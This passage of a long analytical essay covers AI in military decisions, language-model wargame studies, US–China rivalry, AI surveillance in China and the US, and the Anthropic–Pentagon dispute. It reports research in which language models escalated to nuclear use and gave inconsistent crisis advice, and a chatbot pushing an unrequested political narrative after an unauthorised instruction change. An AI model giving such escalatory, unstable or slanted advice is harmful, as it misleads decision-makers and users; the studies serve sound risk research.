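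The importance of this incident is easy to overstate. The story relies on anonymous sources, the Pentagon did not comment, and a human check worked, although late. Nobody was considering nuclear weapons. One source said that the report "almost started a war", but boarding a ship is several steps from war with China, and nuclear use is several more. Liao said in November that there were still too few concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or escalates a war, and this incident shows only how such a scenario could begin.

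#### AI in the war with Iran

The American military used AI widely in the same war. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said it was using "every tool of AI", according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. In January he had announced a plan to give AI tools to about three million military and civilian staff. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, cited AI-directed strikes in the war as proof that AI now plays a key role in combat. However, he speaks for a rival government and may have had little direct knowledge.

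None of this shows which decisions AI influenced. An American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 160 civilians. In *Pentagon AI architect on the future of warfare*, Albergotti (2026) raises the strike with Drew Cukor, who designed Project Maven, the Pentagon's project for analysing images with AI. But Albergotti does not report that AI chose the school as a target, so it would be wrong to count those deaths as evidence about AI.

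There is even less evidence about nuclear forces. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that both the United States and China showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. This could cover anything from maintenance schedules to missile warning, and it does not mean that AI advises anyone on whether to launch.

### Language models in crisis games

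Researchers have tried to find out what advice a language model might give in a crisis by having models play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had each of five models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each model played three scenarios ten times each, for a total of 150 games. The models could choose from 27 actions, from trade deals to nuclear attack.

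GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in about 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions. A version of GPT-4 that had not gone through the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm used them in about 7%. All five models increased their military strength over time, and some runs suddenly became more violent in ways that Rivera and colleagues could not predict.

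Newer models escalated much further in a different game. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear superpowers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, and at least one threatened all-out nuclear attack in 76%. Three games reached full-scale nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step, which the game's random "accidents" turned into all-out war.

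GPT-5.2 was so cautious in games without a deadline that it lost all of them to the other models, but it used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline and won three-quarters of them. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

The rules account for some of this. The side that escalates further gains territory, and a large enough gain wins the game, so a model playing to win has good reason to escalate. Payne also told the models that one of the leaders was unpredictable and tolerant of risk. There were only 21 games, so the exact percentages are weak evidence of how often these models would behave this way elsewhere.

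#### Single decisions

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found far less nuclear use when they asked models for one decision at a time. They gave eight models 9,514 questions based on 151 scenarios, and asked each question five times. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. But the share of answers that chose either to threaten or to use them ranged from 8% to 23% across the models.

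The two results conflict less than they seem to. Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 decisions between them. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it at least once. Payne's rules and the long-running rivalries could explain the rest of the difference. Even a low chance of nuclear use per decision can add up to a high chance over a crisis that requires many decisions.

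Inconsistency may be a bigger problem than aggression. The models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, they recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser who asked only once would not learn that the model might have recommended the opposite. The advice also varied by country. On average, the models recommended a nuclear option 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference need not be bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

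#### From models to leaders

We can't infer from these games how often a real leader would use nuclear weapons. Kennedy and Khrushchev were frightened in 1962, and Payne suggests that such fear may have helped prevent nuclear use since 1945. The models have no cities or families to lose. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers to their questions, so we can't say whether experts would have been more restrained. They do cite an earlier wargame about the United States and China, with no nuclear options, in which models were sometimes more aggressive than national-security experts.

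The experiments are better evidence about AI as an adviser. They show that a model's advice can vary with a deadline, with the country it advises, or by chance. To learn whether such advice affects people, researchers would have to give it to experienced officers in a realistic exercise and compare them with officers who didn't receive it. All the models tested are older than the leading models of December 2026, which may behave differently.

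### Rivalry over AI

AI could also give states something new to fight about. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that a lead in AI might help a country build still better AI, and then better weapons. A rival that expected this lead to become permanent would have a reason to act early, perhaps by sabotaging data centres. The leading country might retaliate, and the fighting could escalate to nuclear war.

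*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes an extreme form of this incentive. A state that waits in a nuclear standoff is protected by its ability to retaliate. The paper assumes that the winner of a race to AGI would dominate the loser so completely that the loser could not retaliate, so waiting would bring no safety. This assumption goes beyond anything existing AI has done, but governments act on what they believe, so a false belief that a rival was close to such a victory could be just as dangerous. Donald Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

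False beliefs are likely because AI is hard to measure from outside. Satellite images can reveal the number of missile silos, but they can't show how capable a secret model is or how an army has used it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that rivals will probably disagree about how AI affects the balance of power. One country's efforts to stay ahead could also make its rivals more afraid. The United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips in November 2026, which may slow China's progress but also gives China more reason to fear falling behind permanently.

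History suggests that great powers rarely act on this kind of fear. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, and Soviet leaders considered it in 1969. Neither country went ahead, although each expected China to grow more dangerous. An early attack could start the war that the attacker feared, and bombing a data centre would not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere. A deliberate strike over AI is therefore unlikely, at least while both sides can retaliate. More plausibly, the rivalry could make each government quicker to assume the worst in a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan.

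### Could AI make nuclear war less likely?

AI could probably improve nuclear safety most by making attack warnings more reliable. A system that compared satellite, radar and other data could catch many false alarms before they reached a president. But no country has ever suffered a large nuclear missile attack, so engineers would have to train the system on simulations and could not be sure how it would perform in a real attack.

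AI could also help states check each other's promises. The same image analysis that might help an attacker find mobile missiles could count missiles for an arms-control treaty. There is little to check at present, because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes building safeguards into AI hardware so that a state could assure its rivals that its AI work would not undermine their nuclear deterrents. This would require states to agree on what to guarantee and then to trust the hardware.

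Direct communication between rival governments is cheaper and has a better record. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Washington used it to prevent misunderstandings during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a similar military hotline between the United States and China for incidents involving AI.

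#### Agreements on human control

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary of the meeting made the same point. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, as having made some such commitment.

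The principle has survived a change of American president. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", its name for AI. War on the Rocks notes that these arrangements include no way to verify or enforce them.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said they had agreed that neither side would launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would extend the principle well beyond nuclear weapons. But VOA reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement. China's state news agency gave a vaguer version, in which Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Rediff's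 *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

These promises rule out a machine that launches missiles by itself, which no nuclear power is known to want. They do much less to protect against bad advice from a computer. A president who has six minutes to decide and approves whatever the computer recommends is still formally in control. Humans also made every decision in the case of the Chinese ship. Jiang therefore wants the two countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they can't use the term for very different amounts of automation.

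### Evidence for each mechanism

| Mechanism | Documented or tested | Unshown |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into warning or command systems | Tested: AI agents break into simulated company networks | AI entering a nuclear network; a state responding with nuclear weapons |
| Finding submarines and mobile missiles | No public demonstration against hidden nuclear forces | AI finding enough of them to make a first strike look feasible |
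| Shorter decisions and undue trust in machine advice | Documented: one false report that nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship. Tested: unstable advice from language models | AI advice changing a leader's decision about nuclear weapons |
| Rivalry over AI | Documented: competition between the United States and China, including limits on chips | A state attacking a rival to stop its progress in AI |

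## Does AI surveillance help governments suppress opposition?

The 2022 diagram's single link from surveillance to a stable repressive regime combines two claims. The first is that AI surveillance helps governments suppress opposition, and economists have found evidence for this in China. The second, that AI could make a regime impossible to remove, is much harder to establish.

### What AI adds

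In the past, the number of people that secret police could watch was limited by how many staff they had to follow people, listen to them and read what they wrote. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and perhaps 180,000 informers for a population of 16 million. Democracies faced the same limit. During the Vietnam War, a US Army programme that spied on civil rights and anti-war groups used about 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*.

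AI can identify people even when no officer knows them. A face-recognition program turns each photograph of a face into a list of numbers, with similar lists for photographs of the same person. It compares the list for a face on camera with those from identity photographs and reports a match if the difference is below a threshold. A higher threshold finds more of the people police are looking for but also produces more false matches. Similar programs recognise people by their voices.

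AI can also link records. A phone's location, a card payment and a photographed number plate reveal little separately, but together they can show who attended a meeting and how they got there. Police had software for this before language models, but it mostly matched exact identifiers such as names and phone numbers. Language models can identify people from the content and style of their writing. Just Security cites studies in which the models matched pseudonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles.

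AI may change surveillance most by reading people's messages. Keyword filters miss sarcasm and euphemism, but an official could ask a language model to rank a city's messages by how likely each writer is to join a strike, even if no message contains the word "strike". A person spending five seconds on each message would need about 700 working years to read a billion of them. If each message contains 50 tokens (words or parts of words) and a small model costs ten cents per million tokens to run, the model could read all billion for about $5,000. Officials would still have to decide what to do about the people it identified.

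### Facial recognition and protest in China

Governments buy most surveillance where they expect unrest, so it is hard to measure whether surveillance reduces opposition. A simple comparison might find more protest in the cities with the most facial recognition even if the technology reduced protest. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used the weather to get around this problem in *AI-tocracy*.

They combined news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Only about a quarter of the episodes were protests, and the rest were public demands or threats, such as a threatened boycott. They then identified 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial-recognition AI, and 28,023 contracts that police and other public-security bodies had awarded to them. One contract required a firm to supply a police department in Heilongjiang,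 a north-eastern province, with a system covering at least 30 million people.

Police bought more facial recognition software in the three months after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a district below a province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the software, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks. This suggests that they were using the software and had not bought it just for appearances.

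#### Why the weather helps

A booming city might have both more unrest and more money for software, so police could buy more facial recognition when unrest is high without the unrest being the cause. Researchers can use weather to check, because a thunderstorm can affect whether people gather but gives the police no direct reason to buy the software.

Weather alone predicts unrest poorly, because on most days nobody in a given place is planning any. So Beraja and colleagues combined 18 weather measurements with whether unrest had broken out elsewhere in China on the same day, and used a statistical procedure to choose the combinations that best predicted local unrest. Purchases also rose after this predicted unrest, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, so unrest probably causes the purchases.

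They used the same predictions to find out whether the purchases worked. In simplified form, their model is:

*Unrest* = *a* × *AI* + *b* × *W* + *c* × (*W* × *AI*) + other factors

Here *W* measures how favourable conditions are to unrest, and *AI* is how much facial recognition the local police had already bought, in standard deviations from the average. A one-unit rise in *W* therefore changes unrest by *b* + *c* × *AI*. The estimates were about 0.92 for *b* and −0.23 for *c*. In a prefecture with average police AI, a one-unit rise in *W* increased unrest by about 0.92 units. In one with one standard deviation more AI, the increase was about 0.69 units, a quarter less.

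The reduction was larger where police had bought both AI and cameras. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did facial recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools. The last result counts against the idea that prefectures with modern, well-run governments simply have less unrest. A prefecture's past unrest did not explain the pattern.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The standard error on *c* is about half the estimate, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. But it is plausible that the effect is a reduction, and the comparison with other buyers makes it more plausible.

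### A loop between police and industry

Police contracts also helped the firms that won them. A contract can give a firm money and access to large amounts of government data, which it can use to build products for other customers. Beraja and colleagues studied firms whose first government contract came from public-security agencies soon after above-average local unrest. Over the next two years these firms produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers.

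Firms with politically motivated contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to begin exporting than firms that had won contracts from other public bodies in places with as much unrest. That is a large difference, since only about 1% of firms with politically motivated contracts exported at all.

In the proposed loop, unrest leads police to buy AI, which reduces later unrest and helps keep the regime in power. The purchases also pay for better AI, which the police can then buy. If the loop is strong enough, repression and innovation could support each other. Many economists had instead expected autocracies to fall behind in advanced technology, because inventors fear the state will seize what they build and rulers fear change. In MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, Beraja says such a loop does not contradict the evidence that democratic institutions promote growth over time.

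Beraja and colleagues measured the two halves of the loop separately and did not show that the additional software made later policing more effective. They also do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

Their measure of unrest also depends on news reports in a country whose government controls the press. They argue that censors generally allow reports of local unrest, and they found similar results for protests, demands and threats. But if police with better technology also became better at keeping incidents out of the news, the study would overstate the effect. People may also stay at home but remain just as angry, so a fall in incidents doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people oppose the government.

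### Exports

Feldstein's 2019 survey found surveillance AI in at least 75 of 176 countries. Advanced democracies were more likely to use it than closed autocracies, partly because they could afford it. The survey couldn't show how each government used it.

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) added company announcements to Feldstein's sources. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. China led with 250 deals, only about 15% of the total, and the United States followed with 215.

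Established democracies made about twice as many surveillance AI deals per country as autocracies and weak democracies. But autocracies and weak democracies bought more surveillance AI than their purchases of other advanced technology would suggest, and they were more likely to buy it from China. They also bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. Established democracies showed no such pattern, and neither did trade in other advanced technologies.

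These purchases coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions. The cameras may not have caused the decline, because a ruler who is already weakening the courts may buy them as part of the same effort. Announcements also show only that someone signed a deal, not that the system works. Nobody has yet repeated the Chinese study of later unrest using data from the importing countries.

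### Language models in Chinese censorship and policing

The Chinese data on unrest end in 2020, before language models were in wide use. In *The party's AI*, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) describe what happened next, using procurement documents, company filings, job advertisements and tests of Chinese models. They work for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, and the Human Rights Foundation paid for the research.

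AI now does much of China's online censorship. It scans huge amounts of material, flags possible violations and deletes banned posts within seconds. Large companies such as Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship systems to smaller ones, which must also comply with the law. This makes censorship cheaper and gives the sellers a reason to keep improving it. Yet more than 100 job advertisements for censors show that companies still need people for their cultural and political judgement. The number of people available to monitor content still limits censorship, but less than it used to, and Ryan and colleagues expect this limit to weaken further.

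Chatbots can censor a topic before anyone posts about it. Ryan and colleagues tested several models with 200 images that included scenes from Tiananmen Square and Tibetan protests. Alibaba's model Qwen, accessed through Alibaba's own service, responded to fewer than 30% of the prompts that contained politically sensitive images. It also refused about 15% of prompts in a comparison group that mostly showed protests unrelated to China, such as those of Indian farmers, so the filter seems to treat protest itself as sensitive.

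The government is also paying for models that can monitor Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. Most commercial models handle these languages too poorly to monitor them, and companies have little reason to improve them for so few customers. Minority languages have given their speakers some protection because few officials could read them, but good models would remove much of that protection.

Beijing is encouraging judges to use AI to draft paperwork and to recommend verdicts and sentences. Police and prisons are adopting it too. These documents are good evidence of what Chinese agencies buy and intend to do, but they don't show how well the systems work or whether they have prevented any protest.

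### What American law permits

The US Constitution generally requires the government to obtain a warrant to search someone's private property or papers. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police need a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location records. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Court extended the principle to much shorter periods.

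Government agencies avoid this requirement by buying similar data. Phone apps collect their users' locations, which data brokers then sell. The agencies argue that the rulings cover only data they compel a company to provide. Just Security recounts reports that the military bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, and that it also bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate did not take it up.

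Few laws limit what the government can do with AI once it has the data, as Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) points out. The main rules on AI in national security came from a memorandum by President Biden, which the Trump administration rescinded in June 2026. Its replacement tells agencies to respect civil liberties without explaining how. A company can set its own limits. Anthropic refused to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and a judge found that the Pentagon had unlawfully punished the company for refusing (Guariglia, 2026, *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*).

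#### Foreign intelligence and Americans' messages

Intelligence agencies also collect Americans' messages while spying on foreigners. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets them require American providers to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, without a warrant for each target. The program had nearly 350,000 targets in 2025, and messages to them from anyone in America may end up in the database. The FBI has searched it for people arrested at protests, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*. The FBI has also searched it for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to a letter from more than two dozen advocacy groups quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*.

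Section 702 of FISA lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues because a court had already approved it for a year, until March 2027, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). FBI director Kash Patel says that over 99% of the bureau's searches now follow the rules, but that figure wouldn't include searches that nobody records. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* describes press reports of an undisclosed ruling in which the court criticised agencies for using filters to pick out Americans' messages without recording this as a search.

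Language models could make this gap much wider. The rules on searching for Americans apply when an analyst enters a name, an email address or some other identifier, and entering it leaves a record for auditors. But an analyst could ask a model who is organising a protest without entering anyone's name. The public doesn't know whether any agency has used a model this way, because whatever the court has said about AI in the programme is classified.

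### Immigration enforcement and policing

Immigration enforcement provides the clearest American examples of AI surveillance in daily use. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used FALCON-SA, a tool from the software company Palantir, to link government and commercial records and find previously unknown connections between people. By 2025, its agents were also using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a stranger's face with government photographs.

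Some uses of AI surveillance target political opinions directly. In March 2025, American officials told reporters that the State Department was using AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students, and planned to revoke the visas of those who seemed to support Hamas. Students who might lose their visas over a misread post have good reason not to discuss the war in Gaza.

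Local police rely heavily on cameras from the company Flock, which record the number plates of passing cars. About 120,000 of them are on American roads, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026). The article also mentions electronic monitoring of people who protest against ICE. Police forces can search one another's cameras, and some have done so on behalf of immigration agents.

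No one has measured the effect of this surveillance on American protest as carefully as economists have in China. The surveillance has not stopped people from gathering, since several million joined the "No Kings" marches against Trump in October 2025. Citizens can also vote against the cameras, and an elected government can ignore one protest more easily than a series of lost votes. In November 2026, cities across the country chose to remove Flock cameras or to require public approval before installing them, Mother Jones reports.

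### Protests under heavy surveillance

Even in China, surveillance has not always prevented large protests. On 24 November 2022, a fire killed ten people in an apartment block in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, where the state watches residents more closely than almost anywhere else. Many people blamed COVID-19 restrictions for slowing the escape and the rescue. Crowds protested in Ürümqi, then in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. On 7 December, the government dropped most of its zero-COVID rules.

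The protests were probably only part of the reason, since the economy was suffering and the virus was spreading despite the lockdowns. Police later traced some protesters through their phones and detained them. So although surveillance didn't prevent these protests, it may have discouraged later ones.

The sequence was similar in Hong Kong. In 2019 protesters wore masks, pointed lasers at cameras and cut down "smart" lampposts they suspected were monitoring them. The government withdrew the extradition bill that had started the protests. The following year Beijing imposed a national security law, and mass arrests ended the movement. In Bangladesh, protesters drove Sheikh Hasina from power and out of the country in August 2024, even though her government had bought extensive equipment for intercepting communications and shut down the internet during the protests.

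These cases show that surveillance can fail, but we can't use them to estimate how often, because successful uprisings are widely known while protests that organisers never held for fear of the cameras leave almost no trace.

### Bad data and poor administration

The quality of surveillance depends on the quality of the records behind it. In 2019 police in Buenos Aires held a man for six days after their face-recognition system wrongly linked him to a robbery. An official had entered his identity number in place of another man's. In 2022 a hacker offered to sell what appeared to be the Shanghai police's records on about a billion people, which someone had left online without a password.

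Faulty face matching is a weaker reason than it used to be to doubt that AI surveillance helps governments suppress opposition. Researchers who observed the London police's facial recognition trials in 2018 and 2019 could confirm only 8 of 42 matches. The force has since reported ten false alerts in a year in which it scanned more than three million faces.

Predicting who will cause trouble remains much harder than recognising a face. Suppose a city of ten million people contains 1,000 future protest organisers, and a system correctly classifies 99% of organisers and 99% of everyone else. It would flag 990 organisers and about 100,000 other people, so fewer than one in a hundred people flagged would be an organiser. A government that didn't care about justice might still find the list useful, because it narrows the search to about 1% of the city. But the government would need many officers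 to investigate everyone on the list, and punishing them all would give obedient people less reason to obey.

Repression can also make the data used to train AI less reliable. People who expect the state to read their messages hide what they think, so a model has fewer honest examples to learn from. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "digital dictator's dilemma". In experiments with Chinese censorship data, Yang found that AI became less accurate at censoring as earlier repression increased. The loss was greatest in crises, when people began to say what they really thought, so a ruler might get the worst information when it mattered most. More data did not easily solve the problem, although material from freer countries helped.

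### Citizens' use of the same tools

Opponents can use AI to identify the people who repress them. During the Belarusian protests of 2020, a programmer demonstrated software that could match masked riot police to photographs of their faces. Hackers called the Cyber Partisans later took personal data from the interior ministry's systems. In 2025, American activists used facial recognition to name masked ICE agents. Officers who expect people to recognise them may behave more cautiously or quit.

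People can also avoid some censorship by running open-weight models outside the developers' own services, because part of the censorship came from filters on those services. When an American company ran Qwen, the model responded to 98% of the English prompts in the image tests, but it still refused many in Chinese. Another Chinese model, GLM, responded to nearly everything.

But governments are better equipped than activists. A state has everyone's identity photograph and can arrest the people it identifies, whereas activists usually have only public pictures and can do little more than publish a name. Alexander Lukashenko's government in Belarus survived the protests and jailed many of the participants.

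### From fewer protests to a permanent regime

There is evidence that AI surveillance suppresses local protest, though it comes mainly from one country and one technology. To become impossible to remove, a regime would need far more suppression than this evidence shows. By the Chinese study's estimate, conditions that favour unrest would still have about half their usual effect in a prefecture two standard deviations above the average in police AI. The study also excluded the few national-level events, which are the most likely to threaten a government.

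Police can suppress local protests more easily because they can bring in reinforcements from elsewhere. They cannot do that when people protest in every large city at once, and identifying a hundred thousand people is much easier than arresting them. But a government that survives the first few weeks can use surveillance recordings to punish protesters one at a time, which was harder when police relied on witnesses. AI may therefore help a regime most after a protest, provided its police and soldiers remain loyal. Many dictators lose power to their own colleagues, against whom street cameras provide little protection.

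We also don't know how long the effect lasts, because police have used facial recognition widely for only about a decade. The Soviet Union lasted 69 years without it and then collapsed, so the survival of today's best-equipped autocracies is still very weak evidence that AI could make an autocracy permanent.

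## Are AI companies gaining power over states and citizens?

Governments buy much of their AI from private companies, including the tools they use for surveillance. A company can hinder a government by refusing to sell or strengthen it by cooperating. AI companies have become much richer and more important since 2022, but in their biggest dispute with a government so far, the government found another supplier within hours. Companies and governments that work together, with nobody able to restrain them, may contribute more to existential risk than companies that defy governments.

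### Wealth

Anthropic, founded in 2021, sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, more than any company before it. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, had passed $5 trillion in value a year earlier.

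Comparing companies' revenue with countries' GDP, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen did with Alphabet, makes companies look too large. If a farmer sells a baker $1 of wheat and the baker turns it into a $3 loaf, their combined revenue is $4, but they add only $3 to GDP. Of its $183 billion revenue in 2020, Alphabet paid about $33 billion to other companies, such as Apple, for sending it visitors and showing its adverts.

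Market value would be a worse measure than the one Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen used, although they thought they were being cautious and that market value would make their argument "even stronger". GDP is what a country produces in a year, whereas market value is what investors would pay today for all the profits they expect a company ever to make. Market value can also change much faster than a company's power. Anthropic's shares reached $115.10 on their first day and fell by more than a quarter, to about $83.46, before the market opened the next morning, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

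The money a company can spend is a better guide to its power than its market value. Anthropic's market value is nearly as large as Spain's economy, but each year Spain's public sector spends roughly ten times what Anthropic raised from its share sale. Spain can also tax and imprison people.

### Chips, data centres and models

Controlling something that others need and can't easily get elsewhere gives a company more power than wealth alone. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of Nvidia's chips and relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had about 63% of the world's market for rented computing in late 2025. These three and Meta planned to spend a total of about $650 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres. The research group Epoch AI estimated that companies' share of the computing power in AI supercomputers rose from 40% in 2019 to 80%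 in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities shrank.

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest models on public sale. They are not fully independent, since Anthropic rents computers from Amazon and Google, which both own part of it. A handful of companies could therefore refuse a customer the best AI, or refuse a new rival the means to build it.

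Scarcity gives governments power too. The US government decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China, and the Dutch government decides which machines ASML may export. Wherever a company builds factories or data centres, a government can regulate or seize them.

### Political spending and influence over users

Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying the US federal government in 2025. In the same year, Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. That is under 1% of the roughly $16 billion spent on the 2024 federal elections, but the money has much more influence when a fund concentrates it on a few contests. The industry is also divided over regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates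 who want more of it.

Companies may have more influence through their products. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, and more than three billion people use at least one of Meta's apps each day. A developer can change a chatbot for all its users at once. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed because the change was clumsy. They might not have noticed if the chatbot had started slightly favouring one political party, and conversations with AI can shift political opinions by several points.

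A platform can also withdraw its services to resist a law. In August 2023 Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada rather than pay publishers under a new law, and the block was still in place two years later. Canada kept the law, so neither side clearly won.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, a contract worth up to $200 million. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the trouble began that autumn, when the department wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses".

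Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. It would not let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and kills people without a human decision. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people on its own.

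The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to *US Accused of Using AI For Spying, Killer Robots* (Borzou, 2026). The dispute was therefore largely about who should decide. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, supported the government in court. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how to fight wars, and that a supplier able to withhold a critical technology is dangerous even if it means no harm.

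#### The ultimatum

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, the department would either declare the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they treat the company as both essential and a danger to national security.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth then barred companies that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic, and formal notices followed in early March. The label normally applies to companies tied to foreign adversaries. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the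 Pentagon within hours.

Yet the two sides kept talking. On 2 March, Emil Michael, the under-secretary for research and engineering, signed a memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Two days later, he wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. The military also kept using Claude in the war with Iran.

#### Two courts

The department had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The first law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a military system. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation under this law and the orders from Trump and Hegseth on 26 March, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. On 27 August she made the block permanent. She ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism,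 and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the law.

By then, the government's technical case had largely failed. Michael had warned in the memo that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude during an operation, but the government later accepted that Anthropic has no access to the model once the military has installed it.

The judge left the department free to buy its AI elsewhere, as National Law Review's *National Security Is “Not a Blank Check”* (2026) notes. According to Guariglia, she did not decide whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are protected speech. Anthropic won because the government had retaliated against Anthropic's public statements, so a company that refused the same terms without saying so publicly could not be sure of the same protection.

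The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation 2–1 on 25 September. The second law covers the risk that "any person" might interfere with a system, and the majority held that the person need not be hostile, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority reasoned that the way Anthropic trains Claude could itself limit military operations. It also concluded that the department acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy.

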